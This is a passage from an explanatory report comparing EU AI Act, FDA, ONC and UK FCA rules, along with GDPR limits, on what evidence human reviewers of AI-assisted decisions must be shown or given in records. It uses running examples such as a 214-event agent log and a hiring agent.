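Article 86's start date is less clear than the others. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the Omnibus left the Act's general application date unchanged, except for provisions with their own dates. Article 86 is outside the chapter on high-risk systems, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only decisions based on systems in Annex III, and the duties for those systems start in December 2027. An applicant who invoked Article 86 before then could face a dispute over whether it covered any decisions yet.

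The second column of this table gives the text in brief, and the last two are interpretation:

| Article | What the text requires | Archive or screen? | Is a link to 214 events enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can log relevant events automatically | Archive | Yes; the manager doesn't even need the link |
| 13 | Deployers can interpret the output; instructions explain how | Manual, partly the screen | No, unless the instructions and output are clear without it |
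| 14 | People can oversee the system effectively while it runs | Screen | Probably not, except with ample time and training |
| 26 | Competent overseers, monitoring, logs kept for six months | Staffing and archive | Yes for storage, no for oversight |
| 86 | A clear explanation for the affected person | Neither; an explanation on request | No |

### FDA's condition for clinical software

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision-support software that meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health care professional's decision. Fourth, it must let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the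 professional does not have to rely primarily on the recommendation.

Software that fails the fourth criterion is a device, subject to FDA oversight. A company that would rather not reveal the basis for its recommendations can therefore still sell the product if it meets the requirements for devices.

The statute sets the criteria, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. The current version is dated 29 January 2026, and FDA still listed it as final in September 2026. The guidance is non-binding, so developers may satisfy the fourth criterion in another way.

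FDA recommends giving clinicians four kinds of information:

| Information | Where it can appear |
|---|---|
| Intended use, users and patients | Software or labelling |
| Required inputs and their quality | Software or labelling |
| Plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the validation results | Software or labelling |
| Facts about this patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs | The software's output |

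A developer can write the first three once for the whole product. Only the fourth has to change with each patient, and it is most like the evidence on the payment screen. In one of FDA's examples, software for kidney failure shows how the patient's data match a treatment guideline and whether any expected data were missing from the record. Missing data should have a line on that software's screen for the same reason that the empty search at E197 should have one on the payment screen.

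The guidance also advises developers to avoid information overload by "prioritizing the most decision-relevant information and making additional detail available as appropriate". Of all the passages in these official texts, this one comes closest to describing a short display with the underlying record available.

Two further examples help with the question about the link. Both concern software that ranks treatments by analysing a database of clinical studies:

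| | Cancer drugs | Depression treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Full reports of the studies | Identified for the clinician | Not available |
| Studies closest to this patient | Identified | Not identified |
| Warnings from the drug labelling | Shown | Not shown |
| Fourth criterion | Met | Not met |

A link to the 214-event log behind the depression software could supply the missing reports. The software would probably still fail, because the clinician still couldn't see which studies most resembled the patient. Listing those studies above the link would fix much of the problem.

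In FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to independently review the basis for its recommendations. Earlier guidance also counted urgency under the third criterion. In the presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain that urgency now matters only under the fourth. One of their examples is software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours, which fails the fourth criterion however good its explanation is.

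The fourth criterion depends on what the developer intends the software to enable, and FDA suggests usability tests only "in some cases". Software could therefore meet the criterion without evidence that it helps clinicians catch wrong recommendations. The studies of citations and traces give some reason to want that evidence, since people often left the supporting material unopened or missed errors in it.

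### Source attributes in US health records

Separate federal rules cover the certification of health-record software. Health care providers need certified software to avoid reductions in some Medicare payments. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the certification programme.

ONC's 2024 HTI-1 rule required certified software to support "source attributes", which are facts about a decision-support tool. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of them: the tool's developer, funding source, release date, intended use, unsuitable uses, and descriptions of its training and test data. Developers had until 31 December 2024 to provide them.

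The rule is unusual because it allowed the plain-language description to be provided through a link, listing "direct display, drill down, or link out" as the options. A link to a raw log of 214 events would not have met the rule, because such a log isn't a plain-language description and wouldn't contain the required facts.

Source attributes describe the product, not the evidence for one recommendation. A doctor could learn from them that a tool's training data included few patients over 80, but not that the tool had used last year's kidney results for the patient in the room. The attributes also didn't have to be available to every doctor. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) requires software to support them, but ONC's *DSI Explainer* (2024) lets hospitals and other customers restrict access to selected users.

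ONC published a new rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. According to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), it removes all source-attribute requirements, along with the risk-management requirements for predictive tools, effective 28 December 2026.

ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* presents the rule as a way to reduce developers' costs. ONC also relied on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information, according to the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. That resembles the low use of citations in chat systems, and it is a fair reason to doubt that the display worked. It is a weaker reason to drop the information, because a hospital's safety team may need the description of the training data once, when it chooses the tool, even if no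 doctor ever opens it.

The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the criterion unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Hospitals can still ask for source attributes in their contracts, but some commenters feared that vendors would charge extra for features that certification used to guarantee.

HTI-5 keeps feedback requirements for evidence-based tools, which follow published guidance rather than make predictions from data. The feedback can record whether a user viewed, accepted, ignored or overrode a recommendation. From 28 December, federal certification will require software to support a partial record of decisions made with these tools, but not a description of where the advice came from.

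### Financial records in the UK

UK financial regulation has the same gap between what firms must record and what a reviewer must be shown. The Financial Conduct Authority's general rule on records, SYSC 9.1.1R, requires firms to keep orderly records sufficient for the regulator to monitor compliance. These records are meant for a supervisor who reads them later and may have weeks to spend on a case. A complete, searchable log could be enough for that supervisor, provided it also contains the firm's own decisions.

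The rule doesn't specify what an employee must see before approving an AI proposal. In 2025 the authority said it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing frameworks, including the personal accountability of senior managers. A manager who has to justify a decision afterwards has a good reason to want a screen that shows E88 next to E214, but the design is left to the firm.

### Legal limits on showing originals

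The rules described so far push companies to disclose more. Other rules limit who may see the original records and for how long, and an interface that links to all of these records can violate those limits.

**Privacy.** The GDPR requires organisations to use only the personal data they need for a purpose. If the hiring agent opened a folder that contained another applicant's medical certificate, the log may now hold a copy. The manager doesn't need the certificate to decide about the driver. The rejected applicant must not receive it either, because the right to a copy of one's own data can't adversely affect the rights of others. The short display therefore has a legal advantage over the open log. Where a relevant document contains someone else's details, the company can use the fixed redaction rules and visible marks described for quotations.

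A vendor may object that the log reveals trade secrets, such as its prompts or scoring method. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing rights and decides what the person requesting it may see. FDA similarly recommends that developers describe the basis for a recommendation even if the software is proprietary.

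Most of the evidence a reviewer needs is not secret from that reviewer. The licence belongs to the applicant, and the contract behind the 48,200-euro payment belongs partly to the buyer. The vendor can keep its prompts secret and still show the reviewer that a file failed to load.

**Retention.** The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, while the GDPR forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. Article 86 of the AI Act sets no deadline for requesting an explanation. If the employer deletes the hiring log after six months and the applicant asks for an explanation in the eighth, the employer may have to explain a decision whose evidence no longer exists.

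Keeping all 214 events for years would be hard to justify. It would be better to delete most of the log and keep only the decision trail for longer. The trail is still personal data, so it needs its own purpose and deletion date. Possible legal claims would be a sensible basis for setting that date.

A reviewer who is allowed to make a decision isn't automatically allowed to read every source behind it. ONC's former rule let the hospital set those restrictions, and an employer similarly decides who may open personnel files. But if the manager can't open the licence, and nobody else with access checks it, the employer would struggle to show that it gave the manager the support Article 26 requires. The employer can give the manager access to that one file or pass the decision to someone who already has access.
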